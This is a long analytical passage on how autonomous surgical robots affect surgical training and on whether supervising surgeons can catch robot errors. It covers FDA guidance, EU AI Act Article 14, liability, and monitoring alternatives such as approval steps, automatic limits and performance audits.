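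Residents at a community programme in Cincinnati did much more of the operating. *Residents underestimate their robotic performance* (Yoder, Elson and colleagues, 2024) compared residents' estimates with the console's log after 66 operations. Senior residents typically operated for 51–75% of the console time, and junior residents for no more than 25%. The most common operation was a hernia repair, in which mistakes are far less dangerous than when dissecting an artery in the lung. Residents also chose which cases to report, and may have favoured those in which they operated for longer.

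Trainees' total case numbers look better than their shares of console time. Urology residents at Ohio State Wexner Medical Center take part in about 400 robotic operations over five years. In *Robotic training in transplant surgery fellowship*, nine surgeons in advanced training worked at the console in 633 of 692 robotic operations (91%). A separate assistant was at the bedside in nearly all of them, which left the trainees free to operate. Neither number measures how much of each operation the trainee performed, and the lung operations at Ohio State would also have looked like good experience if judged by a list of cases.

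Many trainees finish training without feeling ready to operate alone. *Models and Metrics for Medical Education in Urology* cites research in which 64% of final-year urology residents said they could not remove part of a kidney with the robot independently. Their teachers may have more confidence in them. Dann, Picart and colleagues (2026), in *SIMPL data, complex procedures*, analysed 1,694 ratings of final-year general surgery residents in complex stomach operations. Senior surgeons judged the resident competent in about 36% of cases, while residents judged themselves competent in 21%.

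Robots can't be the main cause of those low ratings, because only 150 of the operations were robotic. The residency programme accounted for roughly 30% of the variation in competence. If some hospitals train surgeons much better than others with similar equipment, how surgeons teach probably matters at least as much as which machine they use.

### Simulators, second consoles and recorded movements

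A second console lets the senior surgeon hand over an instrument without getting up, which removes the most obvious obstacle to trainees operating. Rahul, Kumar and colleagues (2026) reviewed 12 studies of dual-console training in *Overview of dual console robotic training for surgical residents*. In the most useful one, Leon and colleagues compared 77 hysterectomies done with one console and 49 done with two. With two consoles, trainees' median operating time rose from 39 to 54 minutes, and they performed more of the steps (odds ratio 3.37).

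Control also changed hands more often with two consoles, so a trainee could start more steps but might not finish all of them. Complications occurred in 4 of the 77 operations with one console and 5 of the 49 with two. The difference was not statistically significant, but the numbers are too small to rule out a substantial increase in risk.

More time at the console does not prove better learning. The only randomised trial in the review, by Crusco and colleagues, taught 40 medical students to tie knots with a robot, half of them with a second console for the instructor. The two groups took about the same time on all four tasks. On one task, they averaged 300 seconds with a single console and 294 with two. A second console may therefore help mainly by giving trainees more practice, without making each minute of practice more effective.

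Practice itself does seem to improve trainees' skill. Klapczynski and colleagues followed residents through seven robotic hysterectomies with two consoles, and the time to tie a knot fell from 335 to 270 seconds. The study had no comparison group, so the residents might have improved as much with one console if they had been allowed to use it.

A second console does not ensure that trainees get more time operating. Beane saw no notable increase in trainees' console time when the hospitals he studied had one. All the lung operations at Ohio State used two consoles. In *Robotic surgery across surgical specialties*, a survey of 735 Italian trainees and young surgeons, only 45.6% had a second console at their centre, and about a third said that experienced surgeons were not teaching them adequately.

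Trainees can practise on simulators without a patient or a generous teacher. Velicki, Milovancev and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiac Surgery and Surgical Training*, cite randomised evidence that virtual-reality training can improve performance in real operations. They also note that a simulator cannot reproduce the pressure of responsibility for a patient. Senior surgeons told Beane that the simulators of the time reproduced too few of the ways an operation can go wrong. A trainee could become fluent with the controls without having practised sealing a vessel she had just nicked.

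Structured teaching breaks an operation into steps that trainees can take on one at a time. Williams and colleagues, another team in Rahul's review, divided prostate removal into 13 steps, and trainees completed more than three-quarters of them in 31% of operations. Recorded movements could show whether trainees get to perform these steps. Guo and colleagues report that surgeons at their hospital began letting trainees operate more after seeing how little they had been doing, although the evidence for this is only anecdotal. The same records include idle time and how smoothly the instruments move. Both differ between novices and experts, and could give trainees something specific to work on.

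### When the robot does the easy steps

Trainees normally get the safest steps first. In the lung operations, senior trainees did 42% of the cutting of a ligament below the lung, measured by active time, but only 14% of the dissection of the pulmonary artery. Sixth-year trainees did 3% of the artery dissection and seventh-year trainees 17%. Guo and colleagues suggest that surgeons handed over this risky step once a trainee had earned their trust on simpler ones. Artery dissection was the only one of nine steps on which the two years differed significantly. Even if the years did not really differ on any step, testing nine steps would produce at least one significant difference by chance about 37% of the time.

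The explanation still fits how surgeons describe their own training, and it points to a problem with supervised autonomy. Engineers will probably automate the routine subtasks first, because a robot can do them most reliably. But trainees learn to handle tissue on those same steps, and senior surgeons learn whether to trust a trainee by watching her do them. If the robot takes them over, the trainee's first turn may come on a step too difficult for the robot.

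Gallbladder removal is a likely place for trainees to lose practice to autonomous robots. Residents increasingly start at the console with this operation, according to the 2026 review *Robotic Cholecystectomy*. SRT-H, the Johns Hopkins robot, clips and cuts the duct and artery after a person has exposed them. If a hospital used such a robot in every suitable operation, its trainees would do only the exposure in easy cases, which is the hardest part, and would do the whole operation only in abnormal cases.

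However, surgeons don't have to use the robot in every suitable operation. Suppose a resident takes part in 150 gallbladder operations during her training, 120 of them straightforward and 30 difficult. If the robot does the clipping and cutting in all the straightforward ones, she can practise those steps only in the 30 difficult cases. If she instead does the first 50 straightforward cases by hand, the robot can still work in the other 70, almost half of all 150 operations.

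Fifty cases is a reasonable first guess for a trainee. *Robotic Cholecystectomy*, an American surgeons' society white paper by Porter, Jorge and colleagues that has the same title as the review, puts the learning curve for gallbladder and similar operations at 20 to 48 cases. A beginner who is learning the operation and the console together may need more. The order of cases also matters, because 50 easy ones near the end of her training would come too late to prepare her for the difficult ones.

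Trainees need not lose the easy cases, but somebody has to reserve those cases for them. Beane's study shows that this is unreliable when it depends on the senior surgeon's goodwill. The surgeons he studied could let trainees operate, but they had reasons not to, since trainees were slower and the surgeons were responsible for the patient. SRT-H is currently slower than an expert, so a surgeon in a hurry would gain little by using it. A faster version would again put pressure on surgeons to pass over trainees, this time in favor of the robot.

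A harder objection is that if a robot placed clips more safely than a beginner, the patients who received the beginner's clips would run an extra risk for the benefit of later patients. Teaching hospitals already ask patients to accept such a risk whenever a resident operates in place of an expert. The extra risk can be small when an expert is watching. In the lung operations, blood loss rose slightly with the trainee's share of the work, but it averaged about 33 ml and no patient died. A hospital could reduce the risk further by having the robot check the trainee's work and stop her before a dangerous movement. Medical students who trained with an automatic drill stop showed no clear loss of skill without it, though that experiment was small.

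Some subtasks, such as sewing, also teach a trainee more than holding the camera for hours does, so a robot could take over much of the camera work with little harm to her training. But holding the camera gives a resident a reason to be at the table, where the surgeon can offer her the next stitch. If a robot held it, hospitals would have to give her another role in the operation, or she could end up watching a screen, as the residents in Beane's study did.

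### Minimum numbers of manual cases

American general surgery residents must already complete minimum numbers of operations. Trinity Health Michigan's *2025 Defined Category Averages* (2025) lists these minimums alongside the averages for residents who graduated from its programme that year.

| Type of operation | Required minimum | Average at Trinity |
|---|---|---|
| All major operations | 850 | 1,117 |
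| Gallbladder and bile ducts | 85 | 152 |
| Basic keyhole surgery | 100 | 234 |
| Open chest surgery | 5 | 6 |

The minimum number of operations residents must do makes little difference for common procedures, because they far exceed it in ordinary work. But in open chest surgery they do barely more than the rules require, so the minimum may largely determine how much experience they get. If robots made hand-sewn bowel joins equally rare, most surgeons could end up never doing more than the required number, and it would matter a great deal whether that was 5 or 50.

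Choosing a minimum number of cases is difficult. According to *Robotic Surgery* (AMA Journal of Ethics, 2023), surgeons need only 5 to 20 cases to become basically proficient with a robot, but may need at least 150 robotic prostate removals before their cancer results match those of open surgery. A minimum based on basic proficiency with the robot would be far too low for prostate removal.

*Development of a robotic training curriculum for visceral and gastrointestinal surgical trainees* reports that experts agreed trainees should record the number of each procedure they perform, but thought it less critical to record hours at the console or how many key steps the trainee completed. Counting procedures may be adequate while a person makes every movement. With an autonomous robot, however, a resident could log a bowel operation in which the robot placed all 20 stitches and she only approved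 them. The console could record whether the trainee or the robot placed each stitch, so hospitals could require trainees to sew a minimum number of stitches or complete a minimum number of joins themselves, instead of requiring a number of operations.

### Regular practice and tests without the robot

Bainbridge proposed a short period of manual control in every shift. In surgery, this would mean regular practice by hand, either in the operating room or on artificial tissue. Residents seldom keep this up voluntarily. *We're talking about practice* surveyed residents at one programme about the keyhole surgery skills exam that American surgeons have to pass. Of the 14 who had passed it, five said they had practised regularly beforehand, and only one still did afterwards. In *Sharper Skills*, 6 of 21 residents had done no independent keyhole practice in their first year, and another 12 had practised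 only one to three times.

Both surveys were tiny, but they suggest that a plan relying on tired doctors to practise in the evening is unlikely to work. Doctors would need time to practise during the working week. The most realistic way to arrange this would be for them to do some of each operation by hand, because the team, the patient and the teacher are already there. They would still need a simulator to practise for rare emergencies.

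The exam survey also suggests that repeating a test without the robot every year or two might keep residents practising, since more of them practised when a test was coming. Velicki and colleagues argue that the critical question in training is whether performance lasts once the guidance is gone. They want simulations to include lost navigation, wrong prompts, broken devices and emergency conversion to open surgery. They acknowledge that nobody has yet shown that AI erodes manual skill in heart surgery, but regular tests would also reveal any decline early.

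Future supervisors should be tested on taking over partway through a task, since that is usually when they will have to do it. Switching the guidance off at the start would be too easy a test. An examiner could stop the robot with the needle halfway through artificial bowel, leave one earlier stitch too shallow, and ask the trainee to finish the join. The trainee would have to find the bad stitch as well as sew. The examiner could then put the join under pressure to see whether it leaked, which is a more objective measure than a teacher's impression.

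A test of this kind would be most useful before a hospital lets a surgeon operate unsupervised. Porter and colleagues report that American surgeons may use a robot independently without first completing a set number of supervised gallbladder operations. They recommend borrowing from aviation, where even skilled pilots moving to a new aircraft must train for failures in a simulator and then fly under supervision. According to the AMA Journal of Ethics, surgeons generally qualify on fairly simple robotic procedures and are then allowed to perform every robotic operation in their field. With an autonomous robot, a surgeon could pass such a check by watching the machine do simple cases well, even if no one had seen her finish a difficult one by hand.

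## The requirement that a surgeon stay in charge

Regulators treat a supervising surgeon as a safeguard, whether or not anyone has observed her taking over from a robot. In the United States, the FDA is still deciding what to expect of people who oversee autonomous robots. The European Union's AI Act includes a general duty of human oversight, but makers of surgical robots do not have to comply with it yet.

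### The FDA's draft guidance and workshop

In September 2026, the FDA published draft guidance on what manufacturers should tell it about a new surgical robot. The 50-page document covers training and labelling as well as the control of instruments (Kelly, 2026, *FDA issues draft guidance for surgical robots*). It is of limited use for supervised autonomy, however, because it leaves out autonomous robots. According to a summary by the insurer Medmarc, *FDA Moves into Oversight for Current, Future Robotic Surgical Systems* (2026), the draft applies to teleoperated robots under a qualified practitioner's direct control or supervision, although the FDA thinks some of the recommendations may be relevant to autonomous robots.

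It is hard to draw a line between autonomous and supervised robots, because a robot can be both. Fosch-Villaronga, Khanna and colleagues (2022), in *The Role of Humans in Surgery Automation*, point out that surgery, unlike the car industry, has no universal standard for levels of autonomy. The FDA's web page *Computer-Assisted Surgical Systems* describes robotically assisted devices as unable to operate without direct human control. That is true of the da Vinci system but not of a robot that mills bone while the surgeon watches.

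The FDA held a public workshop on autonomous and remotely operated robots on 2 and 3 December 2026. Its announcement, *Evaluating Benefit-Risk in Robotic Medical Devices with Autonomous or Remote Teleoperation Capabilities* (2026), gives the aims as learning about users' experience and discussing how to weigh benefits against risks. The agenda also included terminology and future policy. By then the FDA had authorised more than 50 robotic systems, according to *FDA robotic medical device workshop focuses on safety and promise* (2026), a report from RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals. Such workshops gather opinions and do not set requirements, so manufacturers still have no official figure for how quickly a supervisor should notice an error. They may need one soon, because the federal health research agency ARPA-H is providing up to $175.3 million over five years for autonomous surgical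 robots, including some that would treat strokes from inside the blood vessels.

An FDA official's slides from August 2026 give a clearer idea of the agency's concerns about supervision. In *Autonomous Decision-making in Medical Devices*, Agler (2026) warns that a machine's error may take effect before the user can override it, that clinicians may defer to a machine that is wrong, and that people who interact less with a device may lose track of it or of the patient. Agler also lists a lighter mental and physical burden as a benefit of autonomy. But a surgeon with less to do may also be less aware of what is happening, so a manufacturer would have to measure awareness as well as workload.

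Agler's proposed mitigations include human-factors testing, in which typical users try the device under realistic conditions. In draft guidance from December 2022, the FDA recommended that manufacturers report which user tasks are critical and whether their safety measures work in tests. A task is critical if doing it wrongly, or not at all, could cause serious harm. Noticing a misplaced clip and stopping the arm would surely be critical tasks.

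These tests are usually too small, though. The FDA's 2016 guidance on human factors recommends at least 15 participants from each group of users. If all 15 surgeons in a test caught a staged fault, the true share who would miss it could still be as high as about 18%. The surgeons would also know that a test was likely to include a fault. A convincing test of supervision would need more surgeons and long sessions in which nothing goes wrong.

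The FDA does not accredit surgeons' training, so manufacturers, hospitals and professional societies have to arrange it. At a 2024 meeting between the agency and the Society of Robotic Surgery (SRS), the American College of Surgeons' head of education planned to ask how companies should validate their training, according to the agenda in SRS's *FDA 2024 Regulator Session* (2024).

In *Risk and liability in the deployment of AI systems for surgery*, a white paper for the Society of American Gastrointestinal and Endoscopic Surgeons (SAGES), Hashimoto, Marwaha and colleagues (2026) say such training should teach surgeons how each AI tool fails, which patients it suits and when to override it. They favour certification for individual tools, because a surgeon who can't inspect a system's reasoning may learn little about its limits from using it. But radiologists who had watched a video about an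 AI's pitfalls still followed its wrong suggestions, so certification should require surgeons to catch faults as well as describe them.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's 2024 AI Act requires manufacturers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The person overseeing a system must be able to understand what it can and cannot do, notice malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, and ignore or override that output. She must also be able to intervene or press a stop button that halts the system in a safe state. The oversight measures must suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting. Article 26 requires hospitals to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

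Article 14 also explicitly mentions automation bias, requiring manufacturers to enable overseers to remain aware of their tendency to rely too much on the machine. This is probably the weakest part of the article, because awareness does not help a surgeon see which clip is misplaced. The stop requirement is also harder to meet in surgery than it sounds, because a cut artery keeps bleeding after the robot stops.

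The word "effectively" could matter more than any item on the list. A strict reading would require a manufacturer to show that surgeons catch the robot's errors in time. But the article sets no minimum detection rate or maximum takeover time, so a manufacturer might argue that a clear screen, a good manual and a stop button are enough, and a regulator would have no numerical standard to cite in response.

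Article 14 covers a medical device if it is an AI system or contains AI that serves as a safety component, and if EU device law also requires an independent body to assess it. Surgical robots normally need such an assessment, but some may not meet the Act's definition of an AI system, which is one that infers from its input how to generate outputs. SRT-H, the gallbladder robot, clearly does this. A bone-milling robot that carries out fixed instructions might not, so it could fall outside Article 14 even though it cuts the patient by itself and needs somebody to watch it.

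As adopted, the Act would apply these duties to medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying this until August 2028. A month later, it proposed moving medical devices to a part of the Act where Article 14 would not apply to them directly. Any equivalent rules would then have to come through device law. So no surgical robot had to meet Article 14 in December 2026. Existing device law already requires manufacturers to reduce the risk of user error, but it does not specify what an overseer must be able to do.

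### Why keep a surgeon in charge?

A surgeon knows things about the patient that a robot's cameras don't show. She may know that an earlier operation left scars, or that the patient would prefer a larger wound to a higher risk of a leak. She can also deal with events nobody planned for. Agler lists failure to adapt to unusual anatomy as a risk of autonomous devices, and SRT-H's developers excluded about one specimen in ten because of its anatomy. In a hospital, somebody would have to recognise such a patient and do the operation another way. Yang (2017), in *Medical robotics*, expected the risk of harmful malfunctions to grow as robots did more and people oversaw them less.

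A surgeon can also answer for what happened. Jacobs (2026), in *Rapid AI Integration in Surgery Raises Safety and Governance Concerns*, argues that patients need to know who or what is operating and who is accountable if something goes wrong. Jacobs, a surgeon who has also had major surgery, found it comforting to see the surgeon just before and after the operation. Other patients seem to agree, since all 50 in the Tennessee interviews expected a surgeon in the room.

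Most of these benefits do not depend on constant watching. A surgeon can decide that a patient is unsuitable for the robot, convert to open surgery or explain a complication even if she would miss a needle slipping for half a second. The evidence on vigilance gives reason to doubt that she will notice the slip, but not to doubt her judgement about the patient. A rule that puts a surgeon in charge is therefore easier to defend than one that relies on her to catch the robot's mistakes.

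### Ben Green's argument against oversight policies

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, made the best-known case against relying on human overseers in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 policies on algorithms that governments use for decisions about people, such as whom to release before trial. He argues that people generally can't provide the oversight these policies require, because they are poor at judging when an algorithm is wrong and often override it when it is right. He also argues that the policies make matters worse by legitimising flawed systems. An agency can answer complaints about an unreliable algorithm by pointing to the official who reviews its output, even if the review corrects very little.

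The experiment with incision suggestions supports the first step, because the surgeons would have been slightly more accurate if they had accepted every suggestion instead of using their own judgement.

In the US, some software that advises clinicians escapes regulation as a medical device partly because, as Agler explains, the clinician can independently review the basis for its recommendations. This reason for less scrutiny applies whether or not clinicians actually review the advice. The exemption excludes software that processes medical images or gives time-critical advice, so a surgical robot could not qualify. But a manufacturer could still argue informally that a high error rate is acceptable because a surgeon is watching.

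Surgery also differs from the cases Green studied because a surgeon can see the tissue and often finds out within minutes that a decision was wrong, while a judge may never find out. The people supervising STAR and Hari and colleagues' sewing robot were useful too, but those robots erred often, and mostly visibly. If the robots improve until they fail once in several hundred subtasks, the conditions that made their supervisors effective will disappear, and Green's first step will apply more strongly to surgery than it does now.

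Green could accept that a weak check is better than none, because he objects to using the overseer to justify a system that would be unacceptable without one. The robot in the earlier example fails in about 25 of every 1,000 operations. A regulator that assumed surgeons catch 90% of these failures would expect two or three to get through. If surgeons actually catch 37%, about 16 would. The surgeon reduces the harm in both cases, but the regulator might never have allowed the robot into hospitals if it had known that surgeons catch only 37% of failures.

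Green wants institutions to carry the burden of proof. They would have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that people can oversee it as planned, and the public would then review their case. For a surgical robot, providing that evidence would mean publishing how often surgeons catch staged faults.

### Madeleine Elish's "moral crumple zone"

The Hamlyn Symposium's *The role and risks of AI in the future of surgical robotics* includes a discussion question about whether responsibility for an AI's errors should fall on "the surgeon as the last human in the loop". The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described the danger of assigning responsibility this way in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that in an automated system, the nearest human operator can absorb the blame for a failure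 they had little power to prevent, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A light on the control panel went out when the system signalled a valve to close. The operators took this to mean the valve had closed, but it had stuck open. Early accounts blamed the operators' mistakes more than the misleading panel. A surgeon whose navigation screen shows an instrument in the wrong place is in a similar position, although she may be able to see the error through the endoscope.

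The public seems ready to blame surgeons in this way, judging by the large survey on harm caused by fully autonomous robots.

Blaming the overseer is sometimes fair, though. In 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Federal investigators found that the safety driver had been looking at her phone and that Uber had supervised its drivers poorly. Prosecutors did not charge the company, and the driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment. Elish's concept fits the unequal outcome, but the driver had neglected her job. A surgeon who read her messages while a robot clipped an artery would deserve blame too. Accountability also gives surgeons a reason to stay attentive and to refuse a robot they think is unsafe.

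The threat of a lawsuit can only affect things the surgeon controls. It can't make her react to an error in a tenth of a second, or stay fully alert through hours in which nothing happens. A fairer rule would match her responsibility to the time and information she had. If a recording showed that a clip was visibly on the wrong tube for 15 seconds before it closed, she would need to explain why she didn't object. If the robot jumped and cut an artery within 0.3 seconds, nobody could have intervened, and it would make more sense to investigate the manufacturer's design and the hospital's decision to use the robot.

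### Liability for following or rejecting the AI

Courts have decided few cases about surgical AI, so Hashimoto and colleagues reason mostly from ordinary malpractice law. A surgeon has to meet the standard of care, meaning the skill and care of a reasonably competent surgeon in the same situation. A court can find her negligent if she follows an AI recommendation that a reasonably prudent surgeon would have recognised as wrong. Courts have held doctors liable for relying on faulty guidelines and diagnostic software, reasoning that the doctors should have checked important information themselves.

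Rejecting the AI's advice does not make the surgeon safe either. In a survey the white paper cites, members of the public gave clinicians no extra protection from liability for rejecting an AI's advice to depart from standard care when the patient was then harmed. The survey does not show how a court would rule, but it is relevant because American malpractice cases often go before juries. The AI may also have been right. In one of the white paper's examples, a surgeon trusts her first impression of the anatomy, dismisses a correct warning and cuts the main bile duct.

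Courts could find the standard of the reasonable surgeon hard to apply. A surgeon sued after accepting a wrong overlay could point to the incision experiment and argue that her colleagues would have missed the error too. The patient's lawyer could reply that competent surgeons ought to do better, and that the experiment used still frames rather than a real operation. If the surgeon's argument won, the patient might have to seek compensation from someone else.

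According to Hashimoto and colleagues, a developer can be liable for a defective design, inadequate testing or a failure to warn users about known limits. They say a hospital can be liable if it adopts an unsuitable system, neglects updates or keeps using a system that performs badly. But the contract between the developer and the hospital may include disclaimers and indemnity clauses that can move the cost from the developer to the hospital.

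Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues propose settling these questions in advance with "Robo-Terms", modelled on the standard terms that traders use to agree who is responsible for goods at each stage of a journey. Robo-Terms would divide responsibility for a robotic operation between the manufacturer, the hospital and the surgeon. This would remove some uncertainty for patients and surgeons. But if a powerful manufacturer used the terms to give the surgeon a duty to notice every error, the contract could create a moral crumple zone.

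All of these laws suit systems that advise surgeons better than systems that act on their own. A surgeon who accepts an incision overlay makes the cut herself, so a court can compare her decision with what a reasonable surgeon would have decided. When SRT-H closes a clip, the surgeon has decided only to use the robot and not to stop it. To judge her decision not to stop it, a court would need to know how long surgeons take to notice a clipping error and intervene, which no published experiment has measured.

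### Alternatives to constant watching

Regulators could ask surgeons to approve the steps that matter most. SRT-H places six clips and makes two cuts, so a surgeon would have to approve eight actions in each operation. She could concentrate on the two cuts, because a surgeon can often remove a misplaced clip but cannot undo a cut. Even then, she might approve them out of habit.

The surgeon would be less likely to approve automatically if the robot asked her to mark the duct on the screen before it showed its own choice, and continued only if the two agreed. Suppose she marks the wrong tube in 5% of cases and the robot picks the wrong one in 0.5%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in one case in 4,000. They would disagree in about one case in 18, usually because of her mistake, and would then have to stop and examine the anatomy. In practice, inflamed tissue would mislead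 both of them, so the gain would be smaller. Approval also doesn't protect against a slip or a bleed between the approved steps.

Automatic limits can act faster than any surgeon, so they are the only realistic protection when an injury would happen before the surgeon could take over. Their main drawback is false stops, as with the drill stop in ear surgery. Limits can also apply before the operation starts. Hashimoto and colleagues want developers to build in restrictions that prevent clinicians from using a tool on patients it was not designed for. A gallbladder robot could be blocked from starting unless it had identified exactly two tubes, but this works only if it can detect its own errors in identifying the anatomy.

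Independent monitoring means that a second system or person watches the robot. If the surgeon catches 37% of failures and the monitor catches 60%, together they would catch about 75%, provided that their misses are independent. If the monitor catches every failure the surgeon would have caught, the total stays at 60%. The monitor should therefore use different sensors from the robot, so that one fault does not mislead both.

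Hospitals also need to monitor the robot over many operations, because no surgeon supervises enough of them to notice a gradual decline. If a robot performed five subtasks per operation and its failure rate doubled from one in 200 subtasks to one in 100, a surgeon who supervised 40 operations would expect two failures instead of one, which would look like bad luck. Hospitals that pooled 2,000 operations would expect 100 failures instead of 50. Hashimoto and colleagues recommend regular performance audits, and Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues want a standard way to report adverse events. The TruDi reports show that such a system should also count operations in which nothing went wrong.

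The most demanding alternative is to require proof that the surgeon and the robot do better together than either does alone. RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* reports that the FDA, in a 2026 discussion paper on generative AI in medical devices, considered testing the product as people would use it instead of the underlying model alone. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the agency also asked whether software that acts in several steps needs more oversight when people have fewer chances to review it. In surgery, the same approach would mean testing the robot together with the surgeon who supervises it.

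A surgeon and a robot together won't necessarily do better than either would alone. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) analysed 106 experiments and found that, on average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. Combining them tended to improve results when people were better than the AI at the task, and to worsen them when the AI was better. Few of the experiments resembled surgery, but a surgeon can worsen a good robot's results by stopping it when it is about to succeed.

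The earlier example of a supervisor with a *d′* of 2 shows how much this could matter. The table gives the expected results for 1,000 subtasks, five of which the robot would fail.

| Supervision | Failures caught | Failures missed | Needless stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Surgeon who rarely intervenes | 1.9 | 3.1 | 10 |
| Surgeon who intervenes readily | 4.2 | 0.8 | 158 |

Each needless stop carries some risk, because the surgeon may have to finish a half-placed stitch. The surgeon who rarely intervenes makes the operation safer if fewer than about one in five of her needless stops causes as much harm as a missed failure. For the surgeon who intervenes readily, the limit is about one in 38. How readily surgeons should intervene therefore depends on how safely they take over, which is another reason to measure the safety of takeovers.

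It would take a long time to show from patients alone that supervision reduces harm. If a robot failed in 2.5% of operations and supervision halved the harm, a trial would need about 1,800 supervised and 1,800 unsupervised operations to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. No ethics committee would approve the unsupervised group. Researchers could instead stage faults in operations on artificial or animal tissue and compare surgeons operating by hand, the robot alone, and surgeons supervising the robot. If supervision didn't reduce harm in these tests, a hospital could still keep a surgeon in charge of the patient, but the manufacturer would have to show that the robot was safe without relying on the surgeon to catch its errors.
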